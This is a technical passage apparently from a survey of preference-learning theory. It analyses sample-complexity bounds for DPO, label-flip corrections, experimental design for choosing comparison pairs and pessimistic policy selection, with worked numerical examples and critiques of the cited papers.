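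How much worse the chain is depends on the measure. Its s₂ is about 2,000 times smaller than the complete design's, which suggests that it needs 2,000 times as many comparisons. But its sum of reciprocal eigenvalues is only 34 times larger, because most directions in the chain are much stronger than the weakest. Shah and colleagues conjectured that this sum, divided by n, gives the correct rate for the squared Euclidean error. In *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee and Courtade later proved stronger lower bounds that confirm one direction of the conjecture.

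## The first sample-complexity bound for DPO, with and without flipped labels

The theorems in the previous section bound the error in the reward parameter. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury et al., 2024) gave the first such bounds for the policy that DPO trains. These bounds hold when labels are flipped at random with a known probability ε below one half, including the clean case ε = 0, which this section covers first.

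### The estimation theorem

Let the features have length at most L, and let B now bound the length of the policy parameters θ and θ0. Write u = θ̂ − θ* for the error. For log-linear policies and any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(u·(Σ + λI)u) ≤ (C/(γβ)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) + C′B√λ,

where γ = 1/(2 + e^(4βLB) + e^(−4βLB)), and C and C′ are universal constants.

This is essentially the logistic-regression bound divided by β. The bound B on θ and θ0 allows w a length of up to 2βB, so reward differences are at most 4βLB. If Σ is invertible, λ can be zero, and the Euclidean error satisfies

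‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ (C/(γβ√s_min)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Raising the minimum eigenvalue s_min from 0.01 to 0.04 therefore improves this bound as much as collecting four times as many comparisons.

Chowdhury and colleagues also state the theorem for neural policies whose outputs are smooth functions of their parameters. The bound then has an extra term of order B√(α/(γβ)), where α limits the second derivatives, and this term does not shrink as n grows. Since 1/γ is at least 4, α/(γβ) is at least 40α when β = 0.1. Unless α is well below 1/40, the bound is hardly more informative than the assumption that both parameters have length at most B. The theorem guarantees convergence only in the log-linear case, where α = 0.

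### How the error depends on β

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the estimation error grows as e^β/β, so learning fails when β is close to zero or very large. Their explanation is that at β = 0 both responses are equally likely to win, while for very large β one response always wins.

But annotators' choices do not depend on β, which a developer can set after the labels are collected. The exponential appears because the theorem fixes the ball of allowed θ while β varies. Since w* = β(θ* − θ0), a larger β then allows larger rewards, which describe annotators with different choice probabilities.

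Fixing the annotators, and so the bound on w*, is more natural. Then γ does not depend on β, and the error in θ is proportional to 1/β. The ball for θ has to grow as β falls, because θ* = θ0 + w*/β moves away from θ0. The table compares the factor 1/(γβ) under the two conventions.

| β | θ and θ0 of length at most 1, with L = 1 | Reward differences of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 | 95 |
| 1 | 57 | 9.5 |
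| 2 | 1,491 | 4.8 |

With a fixed reward, then, a large β does not make the parameter harder to estimate. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, quote a DPO bound of this second type, which limits the reward differences that a policy implies instead of the length of θ. The bound holds for every β > 0. The number of comparisons required grows as R²e^(4R), where R is the largest reward, so it is exponential in R, not in β.

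A small β does raise the error in θ, but not the error relative to the distance between θ0 and θ*.

### The sum-to-zero condition

The theorem also requires the coordinates of θ to sum to zero. With general features, this condition can exclude the true parameter.

If Σ is invertible, every direction in feature space affects the labels, so θ* is unique even without the condition. The condition excludes θ* unless its coordinates sum to zero.

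Suppose annotators value politeness and detail equally, so w* = (1,1). Half the pairs differ by one unit of politeness and the other half by one unit of detail. With θ0 = 0, the condition allows only reward parameters of the form (a, −a). With unlimited data, the loss is convex and has the same value at a and −a, so its minimum is at a = 0, and DPO would return the reference policy unchanged. Replacing detail with its negative, brevity, changes w* to (1,−1), which satisfies the condition, even though the responses and the annotators are the same.

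*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same condition when analysing preferences that drift over time, but its synthetic experiment starts from the true parameter (1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0), whose coordinates sum to 4. Restricting the parameter to the span of the feature differences, as mentioned earlier, is safer.

### From parameter error to reward gap

A bound on θ̂ matters only if it limits how much worse the trained policy performs than the optimal one. Chowdhury and colleagues measure this as the gap in reward between the trained policy and π*, the optimal policy under the KL penalty. They need a way to compare how much the features vary under different policies.

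For a policy π, subtract from each response's features the average that π produces for the same prompt. Let Σ_π be the covariance of what remains, averaged over prompts. The relative condition number of π is

κ_π = the largest value, over all directions v, of (v·Σ_π v)/(v·Σ_π0 v),

and κ is the largest κ_π over all policies in the class. (It has nothing to do with the κ of logistic bandits.) If κ = 5, no policy in the class varies any feature direction more than five times as much as π0 does, as measured by variance.

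The proof then goes as follows.

- If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the reward gap is at most r_max times the total variation distance between π* and π̂, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses.
- Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(KL/2).
- For two log-linear policies, the average KL divergence from π* to π̂ is exactly ½ u·Σ_π u, where π is a log-linear policy whose parameter lies between θ* and θ̂.
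- By the definition of κ, u·Σ_π u is at most κ · u·Σ_π0 u.
- When both responses in a pair are independent draws from π0, the population covariance of their feature differences is 2Σ_π0. The sample covariance Σ is close to it for large n.

With the constants of Chowdhury and colleagues, the result is

reward gap ≤ r_max · √(κ/2) · √(u·(Σ + λI)u),

provided that λ is large enough to cover the difference between the sample and population covariances.

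The main text defines Σ_π with a single average over all prompts, but the proof requires a separate average for each prompt. This matters for coverage because, under the single average, the eigenvalues of Σ_π0 can all be positive just because the prompts differ, even if all responses to each prompt have identical features and the comparisons contain no information. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the condition number through differences between responses to the same prompt.

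### How many comparisons a target gap needs

Suppose Σ is invertible and the aim is a reward gap of at most G. Ignoring constants and the logarithm of 1/δ, the two theorems together give

reward gap ≤ r_max · √κ · (1/(γβ)) · √(d/n).

Setting the right side equal to G and solving for n gives

n = r_max² · κd/(G²γ²β²).

Chowdhury and colleagues omit r_max², which amounts to putting rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

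This formula depends on the dimension d both directly and through κ, which usually depends on d. The variance of any policy's features is at most L² in every direction, and the minimum eigenvalue of Σ_π0 is at most L²/d. If π0 spreads its variation evenly enough for that eigenvalue to be of order L²/d, then κ is at most of order d. The required number of comparisons can therefore be as large as d²/(G²γ²β²).

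For d = 4,096, κ = d, r_max = 1, β = 0.1 and G = 0.1, with γ at its maximum of 1/4, the formula gives 2.7 trillion comparisons. With κ = 1 it gives 655 million. Neither is a realistic number of comparisons to label, and the unknown constant could change both. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of comparisons needed changes with κ, β and G.

### The condition number is not an eigenvalue ratio

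The largest eigenvalue of Σ_π divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_π0 is only an upper bound on κ_π, though Chowdhury and colleagues write that the two are equal. For example, if π is π0 and its covariance has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, then κ_π = 1 because the two covariances are equal, but the ratio is 9.

The ratio equals κ only if π varies most in exactly the direction where π0 varies least. Son and colleagues repeat the claim that the two are equal. An upper bound on the error remains valid with the ratio in place of κ, but in this example the required number of comparisons becomes nine times larger. If neither policy varies at all in some direction, the substitution can also make a finite requirement infinite.

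### Pairs from the reference policy

*Provably Robust DPO* also remarks that the trained policy need not converge to π*, because the compared responses come from π0, not π*. For the same reason, Chowdhury and colleagues say that DPO's estimate is not strictly a maximum likelihood estimate of θ*.

Neither worry is justified when the model is well-specified. The likelihood is for the label given the pair, and annotators prefer the first response with probability σ(w*·Δ), whichever policy wrote the two responses. The average gradient at w* is therefore zero for each pair, and so for any mixture of pairs. The paper's own Euclidean bound shows that the error vanishes when Σ is invertible.

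The source of the pairs does affect precision. In the earlier three-response example, splitting the comparisons evenly made the estimate of the second weight much more precise, but the large-sample estimate was centred on the same w* under both splits. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, had already proved reward-estimation bounds for pairs from any distribution. If the linear model is wrong, the choice of pairs can also change the limit of the estimate.

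### Where the slower rate comes from

The reward-gap theorem requires λ to be at least a constant times √(d log(4d/δ)/n). The error bound in the estimation theorem includes the term C′B√λ, so the bound on the reward gap has a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Reducing this term to a tenth of its size takes 10,000 times as many comparisons, while the main term needs 100 times as many.

The slow term comes from how the proof compares the sample and population covariance matrices. The proof bounds their largest discrepancy in any direction by a multiple of √(d log(4d/δ)/n), then adds that bound in every direction, even where the discrepancy is much smaller. Zhou and colleagues instead compare the two matrices proportionally, and need λ to be only of order (d/n) · log(n/δ). For d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, λ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and √λ from 0.1 to 0.01.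 The whole bound then shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithms, even if the sample covariance is singular.

Chowdhury and colleagues drop the slow term when the sample covariance is invertible. Invertibility allows λ = 0 in the estimation theorem, but the step from sample to population covariance still needs justification. The matrix Chernoff inequality from the previous section justifies this step once n exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/s_pop. The reward-gap theorem already assumes that π0 varies in every direction, so s_pop is positive and n eventually exceeds this threshold. The n^(−1/4) rate can therefore apply only to small samples.

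Son and colleagues obtain an n^(−1/4) rate for drifting preferences and call it comparable to the 2024 result. But they also assume that π0 covers every direction, and under that assumption the 2024 result has a faster rate of 1/√n.

### What flipped labels do to DPO

Annotators misread questions and click the wrong button. The simplest model of such mistakes is that each label is reversed with probability ε, independently of everything else. If the true reward difference is z, the first response then appears to win with probability

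(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z).

This always lies between ε and 1 − ε, so preferences look less decisive than they are, and ordinary DPO underestimates the reward differences. Practitioners have tried to handle flipped labels with a conservative loss, proposed by Mitchell in 2023, that gives weight 1 − ε to the observed label and ε to its reverse. In effect, this flips some labels a second time, which makes the underestimate worse.

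The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues subtracts the reversed label instead of adding it. Let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the usual DPO loss when the observed label has logit z. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).

To check that it is unbiased, suppose the clean label has logit z. With probability 1 − ε the learner sees this label, and with probability ε it sees the reverse. Averaging over the two cases, the coefficient of ℓ(−z) is

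[−(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε) = 0,

and that of ℓ(z) is

[(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1.

So the corrected loss on flipped labels equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean labels for every θ. The table shows the estimate each loss would give with unlimited comparisons of two responses whose true reward difference is 2.

| Loss | 10% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.42 | 0.31 |
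| Conservative | 1.07 | 0.06 |
| Corrected | 2 | 2 |

Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the corrected loss simplifies to

ℓ(z) − (ε/(1 − 2ε)) · z.

This loss is the ordinary loss plus a term that pushes towards the observed choice with constant strength. In the gradient, each pair's weight rises from 1 − σ(z) to 1 − σ(z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), an increase of 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and of 2 at ε = 0.4. The increase also applies to pairs with flipped labels, which push in the wrong direction, but these are a minority.

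### The price of the correction

The linear term has no curvature, so the corrected loss is exactly as curved as the DPO loss. Its gradient is noisier, though. If t is 1 when the first response appears to win and 0 otherwise, each pair contributes the noise

(t − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − σ(w*·Δ).

This has mean zero, but its variance can be as high as 1/(4(1 − 2ε)²), compared with 1/4 for clean labels. The main term of the estimation theorem is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the same bound requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

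These factors compare upper bounds, and the actual effect of flipped labels can be larger. They are exact for evenly matched responses. When the true reward difference is 5, clean labels have almost no noise, and flipping 10% of them multiplies the variance of the corrected estimate by about 22. The theorem doesn't show this increase because its bound uses the maximum noise level even for clean labels.

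No method could avoid the factor entirely. Chowdhury and colleagues studied deliberate flips in their 2023 paper, as a way for annotators to conceal their opinions. In terms of the flip rate, they prove that the squared data norm of the error is at least of order

(d/n) · [1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²].

As ε approaches one half, this grows at the same rate as the upper bound for the corrected loss, but the two still differ by a factor exponential in the reward range.

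An alternative is to maximise the likelihood of the flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the resulting loss is a biased estimate of the clean DPO loss. This bias does not make the parameter estimate inconsistent, because a correct likelihood still has its optimum at the true parameter with unlimited data. A better objection is that the loss may not be convex. The guarantee in the 2023 paper requires (1 − ε)/ε to exceed e^r, where ε is the flip rate and r is the largest reward difference. For r = 2 this allows flip rates up to 11.9%, and for r = 5 only up to 0.67%.

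The corrected loss can be unbounded below. Suppose response C beats A in 95 of 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1. The correction estimates the clean win rate as (0.95 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.06, an impossible probability, and the loss keeps falling as the weight on C grows, until the parameters reach their bound. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss would keep falling only if C won all 100 comparisons.

Overestimating ε has the same effect. If the true flip rate is 10%, a response whose reward is higher by 2 appears to win 80% of the time. A developer who assumes a 20% flip rate would estimate that it wins just above 100% of the time without flips. Assuming 5% is less harmful, since the estimated reward difference is then 1.65 instead of 2.

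The theory also requires the flips to be random. Zhou and colleagues consider an adversary who inspects the data and then changes up to a fraction α of the labels. Their bound for the corrected loss includes a term of order √α/γ that more data does not reduce. If the minimum eigenvalue s_min of Σ is positive, they obtain a Euclidean bound whose corresponding term is of order α/(γ·s_min), which is smaller when α is small relative to s_min².

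### Experiments with flipped labels

In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on IMDb film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, on such reviews and then used it to continue each review from its first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier scored the results, and they kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 pairs after flipping 40% of the labels.

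After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for DPO and 0.99 for both the corrected loss and DPO trained on the unflipped labels. The conservative loss reached only 0.83, consistent with its tendency to shrink the reward further.

The experiment does not test the theorem itself, because the higher-scoring review always won before the flips, and no finite Bradley-Terry reward produces such labels. After the flips, the better review won 60% of the time, whether it was slightly better or much better. An ideal DPO fit would therefore assign every pair the same reward difference, log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, while minimising the corrected loss would increase the difference without limit. Comparing the methods by mean reward gives the corrected loss an advantage, because mean reward includes no penalty for moving away from π0.

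The flip rate is unknown for real preference data. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε and chose 0.1 based on accuracy on part of the test set. With Llama-2-7b as the policy, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

Zhou and colleagues later trained GPT-2-large on synthetic financial questions, each with a cautious and a risky answer. With 38% of the labels flipped, the model trained with the corrected loss beat the starting model in 66% of comparisons, and the model trained with DPO did so in 60%. With 47.5% flipped, the figures were 59% and 55%. Across five runs, the standard deviation for the corrected loss was about 5 percentage points, about as large as its advantage over DPO. At the higher flip rate, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² is about 400, which makes the roughly 1,440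 training pairs equivalent to about four clean ones. The labels therefore probably explain little of either win rate.

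## Which small eigenvalues harm the policy

A small eigenvalue of the data covariance means the comparisons contain little information about some combination of weights. Even a large error in that combination does little harm if the trained policy's choices hardly depend on it. The condition number κ of Chowdhury and colleagues captures this only crudely, because it takes the worst direction and the worst policy in the class. Han and colleagues prove an upper bound that involves only the target policy π* and sums the contributions of all directions. They also prove a lower bound of the same form.

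### Two matrices and a trace

The policy's Fisher information I(θ) measures how much the policy changes when θ changes slightly. In general, it is the average of ssᵀ, where s is the gradient of log πθ(y|x) and y is a response sampled from πθ. For a log-linear policy, it is the feature covariance Σ_π of the previous section, with π = πθ. For a direction v, v·I(θ*)v is large if responses sampled from π* to the same prompt often differ along v.

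A design D is a probability distribution over the pairs that annotators might see. The design covariance Σ_D is the average of ggᵀ over D, where g is the gradient of the DPO logit with respect to θ. For log-linear policies g = βΔ, so Σ_D is β² times the population data covariance.

Write Σ_D† for the inverse of Σ_D on the identifiable directions, and tr for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The upper half of the theorem is that, for n large enough and with probability at least 1 − δ,

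J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (C_ub/n) · tr(I(θ*)Σ_D†).

The lower half concerns any estimator that sees n comparisons from D and returns a policy in the class. If θ* itself comes from a smooth prior distribution, then for n large enough

average of J(π*) − J(π̂) ≥ (C_lb/n) · average of tr(I(θ*)Σ_D†).

When Σ_D and I(θ*) share eigenvectors, the trace is the sum, over those eigenvectors, of the policy's variance divided by the data's variance. A small eigenvalue of Σ_D then adds much to the sum only if the corresponding eigenvalue of I(θ*) is not also small.

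The minimum eigenvalue has almost no effect on the trace when both responses in each pair are independent draws from π0 and rewards differ so little that π* is close to π0. Then Σ_D is 2β²Σ_π0 and I(θ*) is approximately Σ_π0, so the trace is about d/(2β²), however unevenly the features vary under π0. For evenly matched pairs, standard large-sample theory then gives an average regularised gap of about d/(βn).

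### The three responses again

In the earlier example, A has reward 0, and B and C each have reward 1. Splitting the 10,000 comparisons 99:1 gave standard errors of 0.023 and 0.226 for the two weights. How much these errors harm the policy depends on π0 and β.

Let β = 1 and let π0 give each response a probability of one third. The target policy then chooses A 16% of the time and B and C 42% each. Each diagonal entry of I(θ*) is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244, the variance of a yes-or-no choice with that probability. The errors in the two weights are independent, so the off-diagonal entries do not contribute, and the average gap is about

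½ × 0.244 × (0.0227² + 0.2255²) = 0.0063.

This formula is a quadratic approximation, but it is accurate here. The exact gap is 0.0063 if the weight on C is one standard error too high and 0.0060 if it is one standard error too low.

Now suppose π0 chooses C only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. The target policy then chooses C 1.5% of the time, so the variance of that choice is 0.014. The comparisons, their eigenvalues and the parameter errors are unchanged, but the gap is about 15 times smaller.

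| Comparisons | Gap, uniform reference | Gap, reference gives C 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 A–B and 100 A–C | 0.0063 | 0.0004 |
| 5,000 A–B and 5,000 A–C | 0.00025 | 0.0001 |

The rare response should still have a larger share of the comparisons than it has of the policy's output. If qj is the share of comparisons in direction j and aj is the policy's variance in that direction, the trace is the sum of aj/qj, which is smallest when qj is proportional to the square root of aj. For the second reference policy, the best split between these two kinds of pair assigns 21% of the comparisons to A–C, which lowers the gap to 0.00008.

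### The gap as a weighted parameter error

The proof begins with the identity that the regularised gap is β times the average KL divergence from π̂ to π*. Write u = θ̂ − θ*. Near θ*, the KL divergence is about half of u·I(θ*)u, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ (β/2) · u·I(θ*)u.

To turn this into inequalities that hold for every allowed θ, Han and colleagues bound how much I(θ) can change across the parameter set. Their lemma gives βI(θ) as the second derivative of the gap at every θ, but that is true only at θ*. Elsewhere there is an additional term. The mistake does no damage for log-linear policies, for which a direct calculation gives the exact formula

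J(π*) − J(π̂) = β · ∫₀¹ t · u·I(θ* + tu)u dt.

The paper has 1 − t where this formula has t. Both weights integrate to ½, so the inequalities that follow have the same constants.

### Control of the estimate

We still need to bound u. For log-linear policies, we apply the logistic-regression argument again, this time to the matrix uuᵀ instead of the data norm. If θ̂ lies inside the allowed set, u equals −H⁻¹ times the gradient of the loss at θ*, where H is the average second derivative of the loss between θ* and θ̂. The earlier bounds on curvature and noise then limit the average of uuᵀ to a constant times Σ_D†/n. Multiplying by I(θ*) and taking the trace gives the bound.

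A neural policy makes each of these steps harder. The gradient g changes with θ, the second derivative of the loss gains an extra term that may be negative, and the loss may have several minima. Han and colleagues first show that the extra term is small inside a ball around θ*, then that the sample second derivative is close to its population value throughout the ball. Finally, they assume the population loss has a unique minimiser and prove that θ̂ falls inside the ball when n is large enough. The argument for log-linear policies doesn't need this assumption, because the loss is convex and the design covers every identifiable direction.

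The log-linear proof in the appendix also has a gap. It treats H as fixed when averaging over the labels, although H depends on the labels through θ̂. In large samples H approaches a fixed matrix, so the conclusion holds. For a given finite n, the proof for general policies is safer but has a worse constant.

### The lower bound

No estimator can be accurate for every θ* unless the labels contain enough information. By the Van Trees inequality, a Bayesian relative of the Cramér-Rao bound, the average of uuᵀ is at least the inverse of the sum of the information in the data and the information in the prior.

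One comparison contributes σ′(w*·Δ) · ggᵀ to the information on average. Since the slope σ′ is at most ¼, n comparisons contribute at most nΣ_D/4. For large n, the prior's information is at most half of that. The average of uuᵀ is then at least (8/(3n)) · Σ_D†, and the quadratic bound on the gap completes the argument.

The prior is necessary because, for any single θ*, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns θ* has no error. The result also takes the design as given, so it does not rule out doing better by choosing later pairs based on earlier labels.

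### What the constants hide

The two bounds depend on n and the trace in the same way, but their constants can differ greatly. In the three-response example with a uniform reference, the true constant is 1/(2 × 0.197) = 2.5. If we let each weight range from −1 to 1, the proof for log-linear policies gives C_ub ≈ 89,000 and C_lb ≈ 0.00000009, which differ by a factor of about a trillion. For the lopsided design, the upper bound on the gap is 220, while the actual gap is 0.0063.

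Most of this looseness comes from the lower bound on I(θ), which uses the square of the smallest probability that any allowed policy gives any response. That probability is at most one over the number of possible responses, so C_ub grows at least as fast as the square of that number. If a response can be any sequence of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ possible responses. C_ub also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, partly through the curvature constant discussed earlier.

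For general policies, C_ub contains the factor dim/δ, where dim is the number of identifiable directions. With 128 directions and δ = 5%, this is 2,560. The factor arises because the proof bounds the noise with Markov's inequality, which uses only the average. The sharper inequality of Zhu and colleagues would give dim + log(1/δ), or about 131. The lower constant for general policies contains the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D divided by an upper limit on the largest, so it is weakest for very uneven designs. Log-linear policies avoid this factor because their Σ_D does not depend on θ.

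The minimum eigenvalue also determines when the theorem starts to apply. For log-linear policies, the sample covariance must first be close to the population covariance, which took about 3,000 comparisons in the example. Making C rare in the reference policy does not reduce this number, even though it reduces the eventual gap. The lower bound has a threshold too. With a squared-cosine prior on each weight between −1 and 1, the proof needs about 15,800 comparisons for the 99:1 design. (The theorem's statement omits a factor of 8 that the proof requires.)

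The threshold on n for neural policies depends even more strongly on the weakest direction, the one with the minimum eigenvalue μ of Σ_D. When μ is small, the proof uses a ball with radius proportional to μ. Moving that far in the weakest direction raises the loss by an amount of order μ³. The required n grows as the inverse square of this increase, so halving μ multiplies the required n by about 64.

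### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

It is cheap to generate extra responses and expensive to have people compare them. Han and colleagues therefore propose generating a large pool for each prompt and choosing which pairs to send to annotators. The trace gives a criterion for the choice, except that I(θ*) depends on the unknown θ*. Their rule substitutes the reference parameter θ0 and picks the design that minimises

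tr(I(θ0)Σ_D†(θ0)).

With the uniform reference of the example, this rule spreads the comparisons equally over A–B, A–C and B–C. The average gap is 0.00014, compared with 0.00025 when annotators only compare A with the others. Direct comparisons of B and C help because the target policy gives these two responses 84% of its probability, and the split between them matters most. A designer who knew θ* would put 46% of comparisons on B–C and 27% on each of the other pairs, which would lower the trace by less than 4%.

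When the reference policy gives C a probability of only 1%, the rule assigns about 80% of comparisons to A–B and 10% to each pair that includes C. The gap is then 0.00007.

The rule's trace is guaranteed to be at most C_plug² times the smallest possible trace at θ*, where C_plug depends on the distance from θ0 to θ*. In the example, with the same range of weights as before, C_plug² is about 15 million. The proof also assumes that every design covers every direction, but a design that always compares the same pair does not when there are two or more directions to learn.

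A simpler argument avoids both problems for log-linear policies. If rewards for the same prompt differ by at most R, the probabilities under π* and π0 differ by a factor of at most e^(R/β), and the variances of any feature under the two policies differ by at most the same factor. Σ_D does not depend on θ, so the rule's trace is at most e^(2R/β) times the optimum. With R = 1, e^(2R/β) is about 7.4 for β = 1 and about 485 million for β = 0.1. When β is small, the policy can move far from π0, so π0 is a poor guide to which directions will matter.

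The rule can do badly when annotators strongly like a response that π0 rarely gives. Suppose C has a reward of 3 instead of 1, π0 gives it with probability 1%, and β = 0.5. The target policy then chooses C about half the time. The rule uses only the 1%, so it still assigns 80% of its comparisons to A–B, and its trace is nearly three times the optimum.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that criteria of this kind are not guaranteed to yield an optimal design, because their covariances leave out the logistic slope. This does not affect the rule at θ0. DPO's implied reward is zero there, so every pair has the same slope of ¼, and including it would not change the chosen design.

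### Experiments with selected pairs

Han and colleagues first simulate the setting of the theorem. In the tabular version, each response has its own parameter, the reference policy is very uneven and the true rewards are close together. In the linear version, the features combine a prompt vector and a response vector. In both, they compare four designs: the optimum for the true θ*, the rule based on θ0, uniform sampling over pairs, and sampling responses in proportion to π0.

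The rule performed almost as well as the optimum in both simulations. Uniform sampling needed more comparisons. Sampling from π0 did worst, and in the tabular simulation it hardly improved as the budget grew. This fits the square-root calculation above, since rare responses are seldom compared when responses are sampled in proportion to their probability. Rare responses also make separable data more likely.

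The next experiment used GPT-2-large and IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. It had two tasks, each with 175 training comparisons.

- Choosing prompts. The model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the design selected 175 of the resulting pairs. The baseline took the first 175.
- Choosing responses. The model wrote eight responses to each of 175 prompts, and the design selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. The baseline compared the first two responses.

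Han and colleagues repeated the first task 30 times and the second 80 times, and trained with seven values of β from 0.05 to 5. In both tasks, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The theorem can't explain this result, because the design used the model's last hidden state as features. In GPT-2-large that state has 1,280 coordinates, and 175 comparisons cannot span that many directions. The computation worked only because Han and colleagues added a small multiple of the identity to the covariance.

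The largest experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and the open model Pythia-2.8B. The design selected 80,400 or 96,480 pairs from a pool of 160,800. The features were compressed to 128 dimensions to make the selection feasible. GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's responses against the preferred responses in the data set, on 500 test prompts at each of three sampling temperatures. The selected data gave higher win rates than the baseline at both sizes and all three temperatures.

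A win rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from sampling alone, so small differences at a single temperature mean little. The baseline is also weak because it used the first pairs in the pool. If the pool kept the data set's original order, the two training sets may have had different mixes of helpful and harmless dialogues, and a random sample would have been a fairer comparison. All 160,800 pairs already had labels, so the experiment measured savings in training data, not in annotation.

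### Designs with a different target

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) earlier applied experimental design to DPO with log-linear policies. The paper uses a D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix and so minimises the volume of the confidence region for θ. This matrix includes the logistic slopes, which the method estimates from labels. One version of the method requests labels as it goes, and another selects from data that are already labelled.

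Their theorem bounds the largest error in φ·θ̂ over a fixed list of N pairs, where φ is now the feature difference of a pair. The bound multiplies the uncertainty of the worst pair, of order √(d/n), by the overall parameter error relative to the noise, of order √d, which gives d/√n up to logarithms. The theorem requires an extra assumption about the diversity of the pairs, because the method can label each pair only once.

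The largest error over the list of pairs is a stricter target than the policy gap, since it counts an error on a pair even if the policy almost never gives either response. If the list includes every pair of possible responses and the largest error is ε, then the regularised gap is at most βε²/8, by Hoeffding's lemma. For fixed β, this bound is of order d²/n, but the gap itself is of order d/n when the trace is of order d, as it is when pairs come from π0.

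The two criteria agree in the three-response example when the reference is uniform. The D-optimal design that ignores slopes assigns one third of the comparisons to each pair, whatever the reference policy. When π0 gives C a probability of 1%, this design has a gap of 0.00010, so it needs about 35% more comparisons than Han and colleagues' rule to reach the same gap.

Kveton and colleagues tested their method on preference data built from image classification sets, with 384 features and 65,536 pairs. The version that uses existing labels needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to match the largest error that random selection reached with 32,768. They also trained two small language models, Llama-3.2 and Phi-3, on subsets of 5,000 labelled prompts. The same version gave the best likelihood and the widest margins between preferred and rejected responses, but accuracy showed no clear trend. These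 metrics measure how well a model fits preferences, not the quality of the responses it generates.

Other designs aim to learn the reward or the ranking. Like Han and colleagues, *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) selects all pairs before labelling, but it uses them to train a reward model. Das et al. (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the most uncertain prompts as labels arrive, and measure the gap between the policy and the best response. They prove a lower bound of order d/√n for this gap when the possible actions form a d-dimensional hypercube. This is consistent with the 1/n rate of the trace bound, which applies to the regularised gap.

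Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to learn a reward that orders every pair correctly. They argue that D-optimal designs waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. Their design divides each pair's uncertainty by its reward difference, so most comparisons go to near-ties. If C's reward exceeded B's by 0.01, it would take about 160,000 direct comparisons for that difference to equal two standard errors. A policy that got the order wrong would lose at most 0.01 in reward by choosing B instead of C. A design based on the trace criterion would not use comparisons just to establish the order.

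## Replacing the minimum-eigenvalue assumption with pessimism

A developer can choose which pairs to compare only before annotators label them. The finished data set may vary little in some direction, making the fitted reward badly wrong there. The theorems so far deal with this by assuming a positive minimum eigenvalue or a very large n. Another approach is to distrust the fitted reward wherever there is little data. This is called pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning from a fixed record of past decisions.

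### A policy that more data does not improve

Zhu and colleagues motivate pessimism with one prompt and four responses. The true weights are w* = (−1, 0.1). (The paper adds a third feature that is always zero, so that the weights can sum to zero.)

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a1 and a2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining one is between a2 and a3 and is the only evidence about the first weight. Although a3 is better, a2 wins that comparison with probability 27%. When a2 wins, raising the first weight always makes the labels more probable, so the estimate of that weight is as high as the length limit B = 2 allows. In large samples the estimate is about 1.36, while the true weight is −1.

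The greedy policy always gives the response with the highest fitted reward. After a win for a2, it picks a1 or a2 instead of a4 and loses at least 1 in reward. Its expected reward gap against the best response therefore approaches 0.27 as n grows. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on this gap for every n > 1. The printed proof assumes n > 500, but the result also holds for smaller n because the first fitted weight is positive whenever a2 beats a3 and a1 wins at most 80% of its comparisons with a2, which happens with probability at least 12% for every n > 1.

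None of this contradicts the bound on the Euclidean error, which depends on n times the minimum eigenvalue of Σ. The eigenvalues for the two features that matter are 1/n and (n − 1)/n, so that product stays at 1 however many comparisons annotators make.

### Choosing by the worst case

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues uses the confidence bound for ŵ from the earlier section on parameter error. Let ρ be the right side of that bound, and let W be the set of allowed weights within distance ρ of ŵ in the norm of Σ + λI. The method scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any w in W gives it, then selects the policy with the highest score.

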